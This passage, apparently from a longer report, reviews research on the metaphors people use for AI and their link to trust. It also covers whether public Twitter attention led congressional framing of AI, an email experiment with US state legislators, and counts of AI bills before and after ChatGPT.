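Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor was by using a language model to test whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent between May 2023 and August 2024. The metaphors also became 41 per cent warmer, as people increasingly described AI as a friend, but the competence they implied fell by 8 per cent.

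The metaphors people use for AI help predict how much they trust it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date of the survey accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their warmth, competence and humanness raised this to 21 per cent. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief tended to trust it less. This does not show that the metaphors cause the trust, because good experiences with a chatbot may lead someone both to trust it and to call it a friend.

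None of the 20 main metaphors is a race, a weapon, a pandemic or a stochastic parrot. This is partly because the question asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, so someone who believes in a race with China might still answer "a calculator". But the result makes it risky to assume that ordinary people think about AI using the metaphors in Senate hearings and open letters. If those metaphors influenced policy, they may have done so through a fairly small group of officials, experts and journalists.

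### Whether the public leads Congress

Researchers study that possibility by testing for lead and lag, or which of two series moves first. For example, if the weekly count of public messages about AI regularly rises a week or two before the congressional count, the public leads and Congress lags.

Vector autoregression tests whether one group's earlier messages help predict another's later ones. A graph of the two can't show this, because both lines may simply be rising. The method first predicts this week's congressional messages from Congress's own messages in previous weeks, then adds the earlier messages of the public and the press. If the public's messages improve the forecast, they contain information about what Congress will say next that Congress's own earlier messages don't. The method makes the same kind of forecast for the public and the press, so it can also detect Congress leading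 the public.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied how AI was framed on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. The data included 4.9 million public messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff used keyword lists to find three frames: innovation (economic growth and new industries), ethics (issues such as bias and rights), and competition (mainly with China). One message could belong to several frames.

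Schiff first compared messages from the public and Congress within the same week. The last column of the table shows the increase in congressional messages, relative to the weekly average, in weeks when the public sent one standard deviation more messages.

| Frame | Public messages | Congressional messages | Increase in congressional messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages about AI | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 22.4% |
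| Innovation | 925,642 | 417 | 20.2% |
| Ethics | 242,804 | 413 | 13.1% (not significant) |
| Competition | 189,640 | 187 | 3.7% (not significant) |

These same-week figures cannot show whether the public or Congress moved first. The vector autoregression, which used data from the two previous weeks, gave a similar pattern. Public attention led congressional attention to AI in general and to innovation, but neither clearly led the other on ethics or competition. The public's earlier messages accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention to AI, whereas Congress did not noticeably lead the public. Schiff cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics that found the general public does not lead Congress, so AI may be unusual.

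The 22 per cent increase was small in absolute terms, at about one and a half extra messages a week from the whole of Congress. Members averaged fewer than three messages each about AI over the three years, so a modest effect on ethics could easily go undetected. "No clear lead" is a fairer description than "no influence", because Schiff's estimate for ethics was more than half as large as the one for innovation.

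People who put #AI in their messages also don't represent the public well. Many of them probably worked in technology or wanted to sell it, which would help explain why they wrote about innovation nearly four times as often as ethics. The method can't rule out a common cause, such as a product launch that enthusiasts write about a week before a senator's staff do. Schiff warns that the models leave out events like this and do not prove causation.

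Ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of congressional messages on AI between 2017 and 2019, while its share of public messages rose only from about 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Competition grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of congressional messages, again without a public lead. The race frame therefore seems to have reached Congress from somewhere other than Twitter enthusiasts. Schiff suggests that legislators may have looked to military and geopolitical experts, which fits the roles of the Pentagon's advisers and the national security commission in those years.

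### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

An experiment can separate a message's effect from that of outside events, because chance decides who receives which message. In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six versions at random, with an invitation to an online seminar about AI. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control version contained only basic information about the think tank.

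Stories raised legislators' engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control email, and expert information raised it by about as much. Engagement meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, clicking to register for the seminar, or attending it. The increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 legislators had engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with a story.

Emails that told a story drew legislators' attention as well as emails that offered technical expertise, even though many people in AI policy expect legislators to depend on expertise. Both kinds of email gave legislators something about AI to click on, and the control did not. Clicks measure attention, so the experiment cannot show that either kind of email changed anyone's mind about a bill.

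State legislators in both parties showed as much interest in emails about ethical and social effects as in emails about the economy and international competition. This can be reconciled with the Twitter study, in which the public led Congress on innovation but not clearly on ethics. Legislators may be willing to read about a wrongful arrest when an established organisation writes to them, and still pay little attention to strangers online. The email study also looked at state legislators reading emails, while the Twitter study looked at members of Congress posting messages.

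Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed an AI law, or if its legislature was well staffed and nearly full-time. A campaigner with a good story therefore has the best chance of reaching legislators who have staff to read it and no settled policy on AI. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when more legislators were in that position.

### Counting bills before and after ChatGPT

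Schiff's Twitter data end three years before ChatGPT's launch, and official activity on AI has grown much since then. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, lists 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. It also shows that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide rose from 1,247 to 2,175 over the same period.

Part of the jump in Congress is due to timing. Members introduce more bills in the first year of a two-year Congress, and 2023 was a first year while 2022 was a second. A fairer comparison is with 2021, also a first year, for which an earlier edition of the Index counted about 130 bills. The increase from 2021 to 2023 was about 40 per cent, which is still large but well short of a doubling, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different editions. The 2021 count also shows that members were already introducing many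 AI bills before most voters had used a chatbot. Very few became law in any of these years.

The states changed more, passing one AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, by the Index's count. In 2025 legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states, and states kept adding laws in 2026, including Tennessee's ban on AI personhood and New York's rules for companion chatbots.

These totals are poor evidence about metaphors. A bill on deepfakes counts the same as one on extinction risk, and ChatGPT's launch changed both what people said about AI and how many people were using it. A better test would count phrases such as "arms race" or "just a tool" week by week in hearings and draft bills, and check whether each phrase appeared before the clauses it supposedly inspired. It would also need a comparison with legislatures that faced the same products and incidents but used different words.
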